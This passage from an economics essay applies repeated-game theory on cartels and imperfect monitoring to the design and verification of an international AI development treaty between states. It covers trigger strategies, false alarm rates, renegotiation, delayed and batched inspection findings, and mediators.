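On these figures, the parties would do best with a high trigger and a long race. They average 1.99 a year with a trigger of 3, against 1.75 with a trigger of 1. A 1992 survey by Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly usually loses efficiency, because the wider range separates good behavior from bad less well. In the example, cheating makes a score above 3 more than a hundred times as likely, but a score above 1 only about five times as likely. Taken further, this reasoning leads to punishments harsher than reversion.

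Designing a treaty on that basis would be a mistake. A high trigger works only if the parties know how likely very rare scores are, and no inspectorate has the data to estimate the probability of an event that should happen once in 740 years. Small errors also matter more when the trigger is high. If a covert program raised the score by 1.5 standard deviations instead of two, a trigger of 3 would need a race of 19 years rather than five, while a trigger of 1 would need two years rather than one. The calculation also treats a long race as a series of years with a payoff of zero, and it is hard to believe that two states could race for five years and then go back to the old agreement.

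The parties can also adjust how much restraint they ask for. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, finds that a cartel with the best trigger and punishment length generally produces more than the amount that would maximize its members' joint profit in a single period. The members give up some profit between price wars to make the wars rarer and shorter. The best quota never gets stricter, and may get looser, as demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows. With very many firms, it approaches what they would produce without an agreement.

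The right cap for an AI agreement therefore depends on both the danger of the technology and the quality of the evidence. Experts who considered only the danger would choose a stricter cap than inspectors could support. The strict cap in the MIRI draft leaves a large gap between what a state may do and what it could do if it cheated, so the cap would need correspondingly good evidence.

### Would the parties forgive each other?

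After a bad score, both governments might prefer to skip the punishment, since they know the most likely cause is innocent and each would lose 2 for every year of racing. A government that regretted signing might welcome the excuse to race, but two governments that valued the agreement could overlook the score this once. If B foresaw this, the threat of punishment would not deter it.

Green and Porter reply that everyone understands why the firms must revert, because otherwise restraint would stop being in each firm's interest. This explains why governments would want a reputation for never overlooking a bad score, but not why two governments discussing an unwelcome inspection report in private would go through with a race that neither wanted.

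In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin turn the objection into a formal test. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one course when another course within the same plan would make both better off. Grim trigger fails because, after a defection, both players get 0 when they could each get 2 by starting the plan again. Green and Porter's price wars fail for the same reason.

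Cooperation can still pass the test if the punishment falls only on the cheater. Farrell and Maskin's example is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here. Suppose A catches B running a covert program. For the next year, B keeps to the limits while A exceeds them, which gives B −1 and A 3. A prefers this to forgiving B, which would give A only 2. B accepts the punishment because refusing would only make it start again the following year. With δ at 0.9, accepting is worth 17 to B and refusing is worth 15.3. Cheating in the first place is worth 18.3, compared with 20 for compliance, so B does not cheat.

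Farrell and Maskin show that if players are patient enough, punishments of this type can support every feasible outcome that gives both sides a payoff above zero. In a companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), they credit Eric van Damme with similar observations on the prisoner's dilemma and extend them to other games. In a modified version of rock-paper-scissors, however, renegotiation rules out everything except what the players would do in a single round.

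The repair also requires the parties to know who cheated. Farrell and Maskin's two players observe each other's actions, but a low market price in Green and Porter's model doesn't reveal which firm cheated, so no firm can be singled out for penance. Anomalies at B's sites do identify B as the suspect. An innocent B might accept a year of penance to keep the agreement, but then A would benefit from every false alarm and have a reason to manufacture some. Such a scheme would need inspectors whom neither side controlled.

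Other economists question whether renegotiation would be so easy. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce argues that players' expectations, and which statements they believe, must depend on what has already happened. If A and B have just overlooked a bad score, neither can assume that the other will believe its promise to be strict next time. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* develops the possibility that players punish whoever proposes to drop a punishment and reward whoever rejects the proposal. A treaty could copy this by treating a private offer of forgiveness as a breach. That would work better in a treaty with many members than between two governments that both wanted the offer to succeed.

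In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti ask when a player can credibly object to a punishment. In their theory, the objection is credible if some other self-enforcing agreement would never leave anyone so badly off. It is not credible if every self-enforcing agreement sometimes requires a punishment at least as severe.

Applied to the table, this test favors short races. With a trigger of 3, each state's prospects are worth about 11.8 at the start of the five-year race. With a trigger of 1, they never fall below about 15.8, because the race lasts only one year. Either state could therefore object to the five-year race by pointing to a workable agreement that never requires such a harsh punishment. The high trigger gives the better average payoff on paper, but its punishment is also the easiest for the parties to agree to abandon.

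## How much cooperation noisy evidence can support

In all the agreements compared so far, the parties comply until the evidence looks bad enough, race for a fixed time and then comply again. A treaty could instead overlook a first bad finding and punish the second, lengthen the race after each new suspicion, or give a state credit for ten clean years. There are infinitely many possible plans, so nobody could find the best one by testing them one at a time.

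The alternative is to work out which payoffs any plan could deliver, then look for the plan. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti did this for Green and Porter's cartel in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986). They extended the method to a broad class of games, including games whose players differ from one another, in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

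### From plans to promises

Suppose states A and B are deciding what to do this year, and both will see the same inspection finding at the end of it. Each possible finding comes with a promise about what each state will get from next year on. Once the promises are fixed, the year is a one-shot game in which each state's payoff includes what it has been promised for the finding that occurs.

From here on, payoffs are averages per year, so permanent compliance is worth π rather than π/(1 − δ). This year has weight 1 − δ in the average and the future has weight δ:

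payoff = (1 − δ) × this year's payoff + δ × expected promise.

Neither state may be able to gain by acting differently this year, given what the findings would then probably be.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, compares this to an employer who motivates a worker with promised bonuses. But no court will enforce the promises between A and B, so each promised payoff must itself be an equilibrium payoff, one that the states would deliver voluntarily.

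A set W of payoff pairs, one number for A and one for B, is self-generating if the states can obtain every pair in W through some choice of actions this year and promises that all lie in W. Every pair in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. Each pair comes with actions for this year and a promise for each finding. Each promise is also in W, so it comes with actions for next year and further promises, and so on forever. These instructions form a complete plan that neither state ever gains by leaving. The set has to be bounded because otherwise the states could meet each year's promise by making a larger one the year after.

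With perfect observation and the yearly payoffs used earlier (π = 2, g = 1), the set containing only (0, 0) and (2, 2) is self-generating if the states are patient enough. The states obtain (2, 2) by complying now and expecting (2, 2) afterward if both complied, or (0, 0) if either cheated. They obtain (0, 0) by racing now and expecting to keep racing whatever happens. This is grim trigger again, with the same threshold of one third for δ, but described with two payoff pairs instead of instructions for every possible history.

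If the states' plans depend only on public findings, and not on what each privately remembers of its own conduct, the set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set. One can find this set by starting with every payoff the game can produce, keeping only those the states can obtain by promising future payoffs from that set, and repeating the step with the set that remains. The payoffs that survive every round are the equilibrium payoffs.

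The procedure is simple enough to do by hand if the agreement always treats both states alike. Let π = 1, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and suppose inspectors report a bad finding in 10% of years when both states comply and in 60% of years when one cheats. The highest conceivable payoff is 1, so start with that as the promised future payoff after a good finding. The promised payoff after a bad finding must then be about 0.11 lower to deter cheating. Compliant states sometimes receive bad findings too, so they can expect at most 0.99. That makes 0.99 the highest credible promise, and repeating the calculation with it lowers the best payoff to 0.981, then to 0.973, and eventually toward 0.9.

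If compliant states get bad findings in 45% of years instead, the gap between the promises must be 0.37. Compliant states then receive the lower promise so often that complying is worth at most 0.85 in the first round, while racing this year in return for a promise of 1 would be worth 0.9. Racing is also worth more in every later round, so the ceiling on promises falls by a tenth each time until only zero is left.

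When the two states may be treated differently, the set of payoffs they can sustain is an area rather than a line, and finding it usually takes a computer. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) computes this set for each discount factor. The algorithm is most useful for studying impatient states, which can typically sustain only some of the outcomes that would leave both better off than not cooperating.

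### Extreme punishments

A promise can take any value in the set, but the states need only the most extreme ones. Economists call this the bang-bang result. In an agreement that treats both states alike, the only extremes are the best equilibrium and the worst. After a suspicious finding, the states can replace a moderate penalty with a lottery between a fresh start and the worst outcome. If the lottery has the same average payoff as the penalty, neither state's incentives change. As Wolitzky notes, a signal that varies continuously, such as a market price, can take the place of the lottery. With a yes-or-no finding, the states need either a real random draw or a race of intermediate length.

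For the cartel, Abreu and colleagues find that an optimal plan uses only two levels of output and two sets of prices. According to Pearce's survey, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, after each period of the best equilibrium the firms either restart it or begin the worst one. In Green and Porter's model, the firms instead return to ordinary competition for a set time and ignore the price until that time ends.

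The optimal punishment can be harsher than ordinary competition because it may require firms to produce even more than they would without a cartel. A firm would do that only if rewarded, so the price has to serve as evidence during the punishment too. The punishment ends if the price suggests that the firms carried it out, and continues otherwise.

In the game between A and B, mutual racing already gives each state the least it can be forced to accept, so the worst equilibrium is a permanent race. Real states could do each other more harm, for example through trade embargoes that hurt both. A treaty built on the cartel result would require both states to impose the embargoes and would let them stop only after evidence that both had done so. Governments seem unlikely to sign such a treaty, and even less likely to keep to it when they could agree to end the embargoes.

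According to the same survey, the extreme punishment of permanent reversion is often best even among Green and Porter's trigger strategies. *Bang-bang rewards* (2005) adds that under certain conditions any efficient equilibrium must use extreme promises. By this standard, graduated mild penalties for weak suspicions waste part of an agreement's value, although designers who doubted their probability estimates would have good reason to keep them.

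Pearce and colleagues also prove that greater patience, meaning a higher discount factor δ, never removes a payoff from the equilibrium set. The parties can offset a rise in δ by ignoring some findings at random, which leaves their incentives unchanged. This requires random draws or some substitute. According to Wolitzky, in some examples without either, the set shrinks as δ rises, even when the parties are already very patient.

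A plan can fail when the players become more patient, even if its payoffs can still be achieved in another way. Levin analyses a plan in which both players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose π = g = 1 and the chance of a bad finding is 5% if both states comply, 55% if one cheats and 95% if both race. The plan then works only if δ is between about 0.71 and 0.77. Below that range, a state would cheat. Above it, a state would start complying mid-race, accepting one bad year to raise the chance of a good finding from 5% to 45%, so neither state could rely on the other to carry out the punishment. More patient states would need to ignore some good findings during a race to make leaving it early less tempting.

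### The cost of false alarms

In an agreement that treats both states alike, a short calculation gives the best possible average payoff. Let K be the value that each state loses when a bad finding arrives, counting everything that follows from it. As before, B complies if the added risk of the penalty outweighs the temptation:

(q − p) × K ≥ g.

The smallest penalty that deters B is therefore K = g/(q − p). Compliant states still suffer this penalty with probability p each year, at an average cost of pg/(q − p). Dividing top and bottom by p, and writing l for the likelihood ratio q/p, gives

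v = π − g/(l − 1).

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce derived this formula in the partnership paper that also gave the limit on detection lags. It applies to a yes-or-no finding that does not show which party cheated. No plan can do better than the formula allows if it treats both parties alike and they act only on the public finding.

The agreement has value only if v is above zero, which requires l to be greater than 1 + g/π. The greater the temptation to cheat, g, the more likely a bad finding must be under cheating relative to compliance.

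The discount factor does not appear in the formula, but it determines whether a large enough penalty exists. The most that the states can lose is the whole future of the agreement, which is worth δv/(1 − δ). Setting K no higher than this gives

δ ≥ g / (g + (q − p)v).

The table shows both conditions for π = 1, g = 0.5 and q = 0.6. Each year inspectors and intelligence services publish a single finding, good or bad, and a covert program has a 60% chance of producing a bad one. The last column gives the race length that deters cheating when δ = 0.9.

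| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Best average payoff | Smallest δ | Length of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 30% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 4.4 years |
| 45% | 1.3 | – | – | no length is enough |

With false alarms in 10% of years, the states keep nine tenths of what the agreement would be worth with perfect evidence. At 30%, they lose half of it, because they comply for a little over three years on average and then race for more than four in response to a false alarm. A covert program is equally likely to set off an alarm in all three cases, but at 45% the likelihood ratio is below the required 1.5 and the agreement cannot hold.

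The evidence in the top row is too weak to convince a court. If A initially saw a 5% chance that B was cheating, a bad finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise this to only 24%. The evidence is still enough to sustain the agreement because the threat of a race has to deter B from cheating in advance, and it can do that even if B is innocent when a race starts.

Greater patience does not reduce the loss from false alarms. Patient states lose more from a race because they value the future more, so they can deter cheating with rarer or shorter races, but the penalty K has to stay the same size. In the top row, K is 1 at any discount factor, and a false alarm every tenth year lowers the states' average payoff by 0.1 a year. Wolitzky calls a plan that adjusts its severity in this way "tolerant grim trigger". Without this adjustment, patience increases the loss. If every bad finding led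 to a permanent race, the average payoff would be about 0.53 at a δ of 0.9 and only 0.09 at 0.99, because patient states care about the distant years in which they will almost certainly be racing.

Patience can make up for a low detection rate, however. If inspectors have only a 10% chance per year of finding a covert program but never raise a false alarm, any δ of at least 0.83 sustains compliance, and the states lose nothing because they never race. They do better under these inspections than under ones that catch 60% of covert programs but also accuse innocent states in 45% of years.

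In the earlier example with a yearly score, a trigger of 4 standard deviations has a likelihood ratio of about 700, but it catches so few covert programs that even a permanent race deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.96.

Sources that are too weak to use alone can be useful in combination. Suppose two independent sources each have a false alarm rate of 45% and a detection rate of 60%, and the states race only if both report something bad in the same year. The joint likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the best average payoff from zero to 0.36 for states with a δ of at least 0.9. The sources must be independent, because the second report adds nothing if the same smelter misleads both the satellite analysts and the power-grid analysts.

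Errors added between the inspector and the treaty body have the opposite effect. A theorem by Michihiro Kandori, which Wolitzky presents, shows that randomly scrambling a signal never enlarges the set of equilibrium payoffs, provided the set for the scrambled signal has no gaps, which random draws guarantee. In the top row of the table, replacing one finding in ten with a coin toss would raise the false alarm rate to 14% and lower the detection rate to 59%. The yearly loss would rise by more than half, from 0.1 to 0.16.

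The temptation in these examples is only half the value of the agreement. The next table shows what larger temptations require, again with π = 1 and a detection rate of 60%.

| Temptation g | Likelihood ratio needed for any cooperation | Likelihood ratio needed to keep 90% of π | Highest false alarm rate that keeps 90% | Smallest δ that keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 10% | 0.53 |
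| 10 | 11 | 101 | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,001 | 0.06% | 0.995 |

If a secret lead in AI is worth a hundred times the yearly value of the agreement, the inspectorate can raise at most one false alarm in about 1,700 years. No inspectorate could show that it met this standard using an ambiguous signal such as electricity consumption. It might come close with evidence that has few innocent explanations, such as a captured model or the testimony of several engineers. When the temptation to cheat is large, inspectors should look for this less ambiguous evidence, because patience cannot make up for a likelihood ratio below the minimum.

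### A limit that includes private evidence

Promises tied to findings work only if both states see the findings. If A has a secret source, the two governments begin each year with different information, and each has to guess what the other knows. Their play from that point on is no longer an equilibrium of the same game started afresh, so the method of self-generating sets fails.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, prove a limit that holds anyway:

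gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) is a revised version of an earlier paper. The inequality holds in every equilibrium, for each party and each way of cheating.

The gain is how much a party would raise its average payoff by cheating in a given way throughout. If the plan has B comply half the time, and cheating at those times adds 0.5 to B's payoff, the gain is 0.25.

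Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, take the change as a proportion of its probability under compliance, square it, and average over the signals that compliance would produce. For a yes-or-no finding this comes to

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

In the earlier example, false alarm rates of 10%, 30% and 45% give detectabilities of about 2.8, 0.43 and 0.09. Detectability, like the gain, counts only for the share of time when the party is supposed to comply. It grows without bound as p approaches zero, so the inequality sets no limit when evidence is conclusive.

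The payoff variance measures how much a party's yearly payoff fluctuates when everyone follows the plan. If both states complied every year, the variance would be zero, and by the inequality the plan could not deter any temptation to cheat. So when evidence is noisy, every plan that deters cheating, not only Green and Porter's, includes needless punishments.

The remaining factor measures patience. It rises from 9 when δ is 0.9 to 99 when δ is 0.99, but because of the square root, this elevenfold increase raises the limit on temptation only by a factor of 3.3. Earlier bounds on incentives lacked the square root because they considered one moment at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider the average over the whole relationship, since a plan can make the future depend heavily on one year's findings only if other years' findings count for less.

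Their proof tracks how the party's prospects and payoffs vary. To deter cheating in a given year, that year's signals must change the party's prospects by a minimum amount, which is larger when the signals are weak. These changes must soon affect actual payoffs, because distant payoffs count for little. The actual variation in payoffs must therefore be large enough to account for the sum of the minimum changes over all years.

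In the case with 30% false alarms and a δ of 0.9, the states spend half of their discounted time complying and half racing. The gain from cheating and the variance are both 0.25, and detectability averages 0.21 over the whole time. The limit on the gain is therefore about 0.69, well above the actual 0.25. With 45% false alarms, the same division of time would give a limit of 0.32, still above 0.25, even though no plan that treats both states alike can work at that rate. Satisfying the inequality is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient.

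Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which π and g are both 1 and a party that cooperates alone gets −1. Each party's conduct produces its own yes-or-no signal, which is correct with the same probability whether the party cooperates or cheats. The table shows the largest share of time, weighted by discounting, in which both parties could cooperate under Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality.

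| Signal is correct | Detectability | Upper limit at δ = 0.9 | Upper limit at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0016 | 3.5% | 28% |
| 55% | 0.04 | 48% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.17 | 79% | 98% |
| 90% | 7.1 | 99% | more than 99.9% |

Patience matters a lot here, although it did not improve the average payoff in the likelihood-ratio formula. That formula applies when a bad finding counts equally against both states and both must be punished. With a separate signal about each state, they can shift payoffs from the suspect to the other state instead of lowering both. Cooperation is impossible under any kind of monitoring if detectability is small enough relative to 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse for public signals that are separate for each state. When detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, the states can reach nearly every outcome that both prefer to having no agreement.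 The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs.

The converse also requires that no signal be too rare. The trigger of 4 standard deviations shows why. Its detectability is about 16, far higher than that of the usable evidence in the earlier examples, because an innocent state almost never sets it off. Yet it deterred nobody at a δ of 0.9.

To cover private evidence, Sugaya and Wolitzky use what they call the blind game, in which a neutral mediator sees every signal that any party would have seen and the parties see none of them. Each period, the mediator privately recommends an action to each party. The blind game can reproduce any outcome the parties could reach if they saw the signals themselves, however the signals were divided among them. Any limit on cooperation in the blind game therefore holds for every way of sharing or hiding the same evidence.

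An AI agreement depends on how well a covert program could be detected from the combined information of the American and Chinese intelligence services, the inspectors and the other members. If such a program would hardly change the odds of anything they observe, no treaty body could sustain the agreement by pooling their reports or controlling who saw them. The body would need new sources of evidence, such as inspections of sites nobody visits now.

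A real treaty body would also depend on what governments chose to tell it. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a tighter limit for a mediator who relies on reports from the parties. In that case, detectability must be measured on the assumption that a cheat also submits whichever false report best hides the cheating. If most of the evidence about B's data centers came from meters that B read and reported, that evidence would add little to detectability, even if the meters were perfectly accurate.

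## When later or less frequent reports help

Inspection findings can be late as well as unreliable. In the earlier case, π = 1, g = 0.5, and inspectors report a bad finding in 10% of years when both states comply and in 60% when one cheats. If each finding arrives before the next year begins, the states can keep 0.9 of the agreement's yearly value as long as δ is at least 0.53. Now suppose each finding arrives k years late.

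The states could handle the delay by playing k + 1 separate games in turn. With k = 1, they play one game in odd years and another in even years. What they do in 2031 depends only on findings about 2029, 2027 and so on, all of which have arrived. No evidence is late within either game, but the next round is two years away, so it has a weight of δ² instead of δ. In general, each interleaved game has a discount factor of δ^(k+1), which must meet the old threshold:

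δ^(k+1) ≥ 0.53.

The yearly δ must therefore be at least 0.73 for a delay of one year and 0.85 for a delay of three.

The result for a one-year delay hardly depends on letting the states race in odd years and cooperate in even ones, which no government would do. If the states instead end the agreement for good when a bad finding arrives, they need almost exactly the same δ. Once B has cheated, it expects the agreement to end soon anyway, so it has less to lose by cheating again.

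A known delay makes the agreement harder to sustain but doesn't reduce its value, because states that are patient enough still get 0.9 from it. Noise shortens the delay before a response that they can tolerate. At a δ of 0.9, the limit is about ten years if the evidence is conclusive, about six years if false alarms occur in 10% of years, and two and a half years if they occur in 30%.

### Waiting until everyone has the evidence

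Real evidence would not arrive on a fixed date. A might learn about B's factory in March while a third member hears nothing until September, and neither would know what the other had seen. If A stopped complying in April, the third member might take this for an unprovoked breach.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show that sufficiently patient players can get around this problem by waiting before they respond to signals. If every signal arrives within k periods, the players can make the lag harmless by splitting the repeated game into interleaved games. If the lag has no upper limit, they wait long enough for nearly all signals to arrive and ignore any that come later.

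One version of the result covers two players whose signals are almost perfect when they arrive. Another allows several players and noisy public signals, but requires that the players can message one another quickly. After the wait, each player reports the signal or says that none arrived. If the reports conflict, or nobody has seen a signal, cooperation ends for good. A player who saw nothing is therefore tempted to invent a report to save the agreement, and will admit seeing nothing only if someone else has probably seen the signal. So the signal must rarely be late for everyone at once.

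Both versions also assume that each signal shows which period it concerns. A hidden stock of chips might prove that B cheated without showing when. A treaty body that followed the strategy literally would disregard proof about 2029 that surfaced in 2035, even if the program were still running. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible despite uncertainty about who has seen what, but it does not establish how patient the parties must be. Fudenberg and colleagues also leave open how quickly lags can lengthen as patience grows without invalidating the result.

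### Two findings at a time

Late reports can even help, as Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in the partnership paper that gave the likelihood-ratio formula. Suppose inspectors still make a finding every year but publish them two at a time, and the states race only if both findings are bad. If everyone complies, the chance of a race is 10% of 10%, or 1%. It rises to 6% if B cheats in one of the two years and to 36% if it cheats in both.

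Without discounting, B gains 0.5 by cheating for a year and raises the risk of a race by five percentage points, so it must lose 10 in a race to be deterred. Compliant states suffer this loss in 1% of two-year batches, which averages 0.05 a year. That is half the 0.1 a year they lose to noise with yearly publication.

One punishment can deter cheating in both years because B makes each decision without knowing the other year's finding. That finding may be bad, in which case this year's finding determines whether a race begins. Two bad findings are six times as likely if B cheats once as if it never cheats, the same likelihood ratio as for a single finding. The formula therefore gives the same loss of 0.1, but the states now incur it once every two years instead of every year. Cheating in the second year as well would add 30 percentage points to the risk of a race, so a state that would not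 cheat once would not cheat twice.

For batches of t periods, the best average payoff under this rule is

v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^t)] × g/(l − 1).

As δ approaches 1, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1/t, so the cost of noise falls to g/(t(l − 1)).

The catch is the size of the punishment. In a batch of four, all four findings come out bad in one case in 10,000 if everyone complies, and in six cases in 10,000 if B cheats once. To deter a gain of 0.5 with so small a change in risk, the race would have to cost B about 1,000 years of the agreement's benefits. At a δ of 0.9, the whole future of the agreement is worth less than ten. A permanent race is a large enough threat only if

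δ^t × p^(t−1) × (q − p) × v ≥ (1 − δ)g.

The first four rows of the table apply this condition. The last two use a milder rule that allows some good findings in the batch.

| The states race after | Yearly cost of noise if δ is close to 1 | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad finding, published yearly | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Two bad findings out of two | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Three out of three | 0.033 | 0.991 |
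| Four out of four | 0.025 | 0.999 |
| At least three out of four | 0.034 | 0.976 |
| At least two out of four | 0.054 | 0.87 |

A yearly δ of 0.999 means a discount rate of about 0.1%, which no government has. If the states accept two bad findings out of four as grounds for a race, batching still cuts the loss from noise almost in half and requires a δ of only 0.87. Most of the benefit therefore comes from looking at several years together. Requiring all four findings to be bad adds little benefit, and the states would have to be much more patient.

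The periods could also be shorter than a year. If inspectors could produce findings of the same quality every month, batches of three would work for any government with a discount rate below about 11% a year. But a month of observation will usually reveal less than a year of it, sometimes much less.

### When silence is the bad sign

How much is lost depends on the form of the evidence. Some evidence arrives as separate events at irregular times. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce divide such events into bad news, which comes more often when someone cheats, and good news, which comes more often when everyone complies. An engineer's leak about a hidden cluster would be bad news, while a spot check that finds registered chips where they should be would be good news.

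Suppose leaks of this kind, some of them mistaken, occur on average 0.1 times a year when both states comply and 0.6 times a year when one cheats. The states can respond to each leak as it happens. A leak is very unlikely in any single week, but it is still six times as likely when one state cheats, so the states can keep 90% of the agreement's value however often they review the evidence.

When reports carry good news, such as successful checks, a lack of reports suggests cheating. Suppose successful checks occur on average twice a year if the states comply and once every two years if one cheats. A whole year without one happens 14% of the time under compliance and 61% under cheating. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which lets the states keep 0.86. A month without one happens 85% of the time under compliance and 96% under cheating, a ratio of 1.13, which is below the 1.5 that any cooperation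 requires here. States that reviewed their agreement monthly on this evidence could not sustain it, however patient they were. At these rates, the shortest workable review interval is a little over three months.

An inspectorate that mainly collects confirmations should therefore give them time to accumulate before treating a lack of them as a warning, but it has no such reason to delay reporting a leak.

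### Why frequent decisions can destroy cooperation

Much evidence about AI development, such as electricity use and chip sales, would vary continuously, unlike leaks or spot checks. Sannikov and Skrzypacz study this type of evidence in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, which models a market with two firms that sell an identical product. The firms see a noisy price that depends on their total output, and they can adjust production at regular intervals. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the best profit they can sustain falls to what they would earn without colluding.

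Shorter intervals also reduce what a cheat can gain before the other firm responds, which would make collusion easier if the evidence were perfect. But when the evidence is noisy, shorter intervals leave the firms with less information for each decision, and this outweighs the smaller gain from cheating. That gain shrinks in proportion to the interval's length, while the false alarms the firms must accept to deter cheating shrink more slowly, roughly with the square root of the length. Once the intervals are short enough, the resulting price wars cost the firms more than collusion earns them.

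The same is true of the yearly anomaly score from the earlier example. A covert program raises the score by two standard deviations over a year. If the evidence accumulates evenly, a month of cheating raises it by only a twelfth as much, but the standard deviation of a month's chance variation is still 29% of the yearly one. The table uses π = 1, g = 0.5 and a yearly δ of 0.9, with the best trigger for each interval and a permanent race as the penalty.

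| States see the score and choose what to do | Effect of cheating, in standard deviations | Share of the agreement's value they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 | More than 99% |
| Once a month | 0.58 | 90% |
| Once a week | 0.28 | 65% |
| Once a day | 0.10 | None |

Very long intervals also fail, because beyond about ten years B would cheat even if the evidence were perfect. The best interval is therefore between very short and very long. In a numerical example by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, each firm earns 0.111 without collusion and would earn 0.125 if the firms split the monopoly profit equally. If they adjust output 100 times a year, each firm earns at most 0.113 by colluding.

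The firms could not escape by judging only the yearly average price, because they would still see the daily prices. After a run of high prices, a firm can safely produce more, since the average is unlikely to fall low enough to start a price war. After a run of low prices, each firm has to cut back to avoid a price war, but it can expect the other to bear part of that cost. Both firms therefore overproduce from the start.

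Less frequent reports can help if nobody sees the evidence between them. Suppose A and B can change course on any day, but the score comes out only once a year. B could then cheat for only a few days, which makes deterrence harder than in the table's first row. The states can still keep about 90% of the agreement's value, whereas they keep none of it with daily scores. Sannikov and Skrzypacz likewise find that an industry survey released at fixed intervals can make collusion possible again, because the firms can ignore prices and rely on the survey.

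The cartel that sold lysine, an animal feed additive, made a similar change. Its members first tried to hold a target price, and when the price fell they could only accuse one another. They then had their trade association collect every member's sales each month, and a company that sold more than its allotment had to buy from those that had sold less. The new reports were both less frequent and specific to each company, so it is unclear from this case how much the monthly interval contributed.

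Identifying the cheat seems to matter more than the timing of reports. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result depends on a price that reflects only total output. Because overproduction by either firm looks the same, even payments between the firms cannot sustain collusion. By contrast, Sugaya and Wolitzky's general limit on cooperation hardly changes when decisions become more frequent. Moving from monthly to daily decisions reduces the detectability of cheating in one period and that period's weight in the players' payoffs by nearly the same factor. The evidence is still there, but if it implicates both states equally, using it means punishing both.

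### Keeping the findings sealed

Batching works only if the parties do not learn the results early. In a batch of two, a state that knew the first finding was good could cheat in the second year without fearing a race. Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, points out this weakness and proposes a neutral mediator, such as a trade association, to keep firms uncertain.

In Rahman's scheme, the mediator privately tells each firm how much to produce, usually the collusive amount but occasionally a little more or less. It also keeps a secret score for each firm, based on the market price and on what it asked both firms to do. Disobeying tends to raise a firm's score, but a firm that obeys cannot tell from the public price whether its own score is rising or falling. At the end of a long block, the mediator reveals its instructions, and a firm whose score exceeds a threshold loses part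 of its future profits.

Rahman proves that very patient firms can achieve almost the full monopoly profit in this way, even with prices of the type that Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider. The proof requires that cheating exceed a minimum size and that demand respond to output in a way that lets the mediator's instructions expose disobedience. A straight-line demand curve, like the one in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, does not qualify. An AI inspectorate might hide its interim assessments, but it could hardly send governments secret instructions to exceed a cap now and then.

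It would also have trouble enforcing the secrecy. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that if firms could secretly choose how soon to see prices, each would want to see them as early as possible, and collusion would fail. A sealed inspection file would be an obvious target for governments' intelligence services, and B would have the most reason to read it when deciding whether it could safely cheat.

Keeping findings secret may not be worth this trouble when they show who cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, compare a game in which everyone sees the signals with one in which only a mediator does. If the signals can distinguish one player's cheating from another's, withholding them gains little as players become very patient, because both arrangements approach full efficiency at essentially the same rate. Combining signals over a long time gives more reliable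 evidence but requires larger rewards and punishments. These are harder to provide by shifting benefits from one player to another, so more of the punishment has to fall on everyone, which roughly cancels the gain in accuracy. Sugaya and Wolitzky attribute the large gains in the partnership and flexible-production models to signals that don't reveal which player cheated. Their result applies in the limit as players become very patient, so withholding findings could still help governments with ordinary discount rates.

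### Which findings an inspectorate could hold back

Batching reports works best for violations that bring small, steady gains. For example, a state might run its declared data centers slightly above the permitted level every month. Each month's excess could be a measurement error, and one more month would not change the balance of power, so reacting to each reading would produce many needless disputes. Inspectors could instead record the readings continuously and publish them once a year, with the total determining whether to trigger a response.

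If a covert program needs only one uninterrupted stretch, B can run it between two annual reports, as it could between scheduled inspections, and then stop. The evidence then doesn't accumulate as it would against a state that cheated every year. With yearly findings, one year of cheating has a 60% chance of setting off the alarm. That chance falls to 6% if the alarm requires two bad findings out of two, and to 0.06% if it requires four out of four. If B could use the program to win outright before the batch closed, the report would not deter it.

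Even without such a breakout, batching narrows the range of temptations an agreement can deter. At a yearly δ of 0.95, with the same inspectors as before, yearly publication can deter a temptation of up to about 3.3 times the agreement's yearly value. If reports are published in pairs and a race follows only after two bad findings, the limit falls to about 0.8 times that value. For batches of four under the strictest rule, it is below one hundredth of that value. The gain from a secret lead in AI may be far larger than any of these limits, in which case an agreement could not accept the extra leniency of batching.

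An inspectorate should therefore sort its findings by what they could reveal. It could save ambiguous readings from declared sites for a periodic report, but it should immediately pass on anything that points to an undeclared cluster, even if the evidence is far from conclusive. That early notice could lead to a visit to the suspected site instead of a race, and the visit would give the parties better evidence while they still had time to act on it.

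## Secret intelligence and uncertainty about who defected

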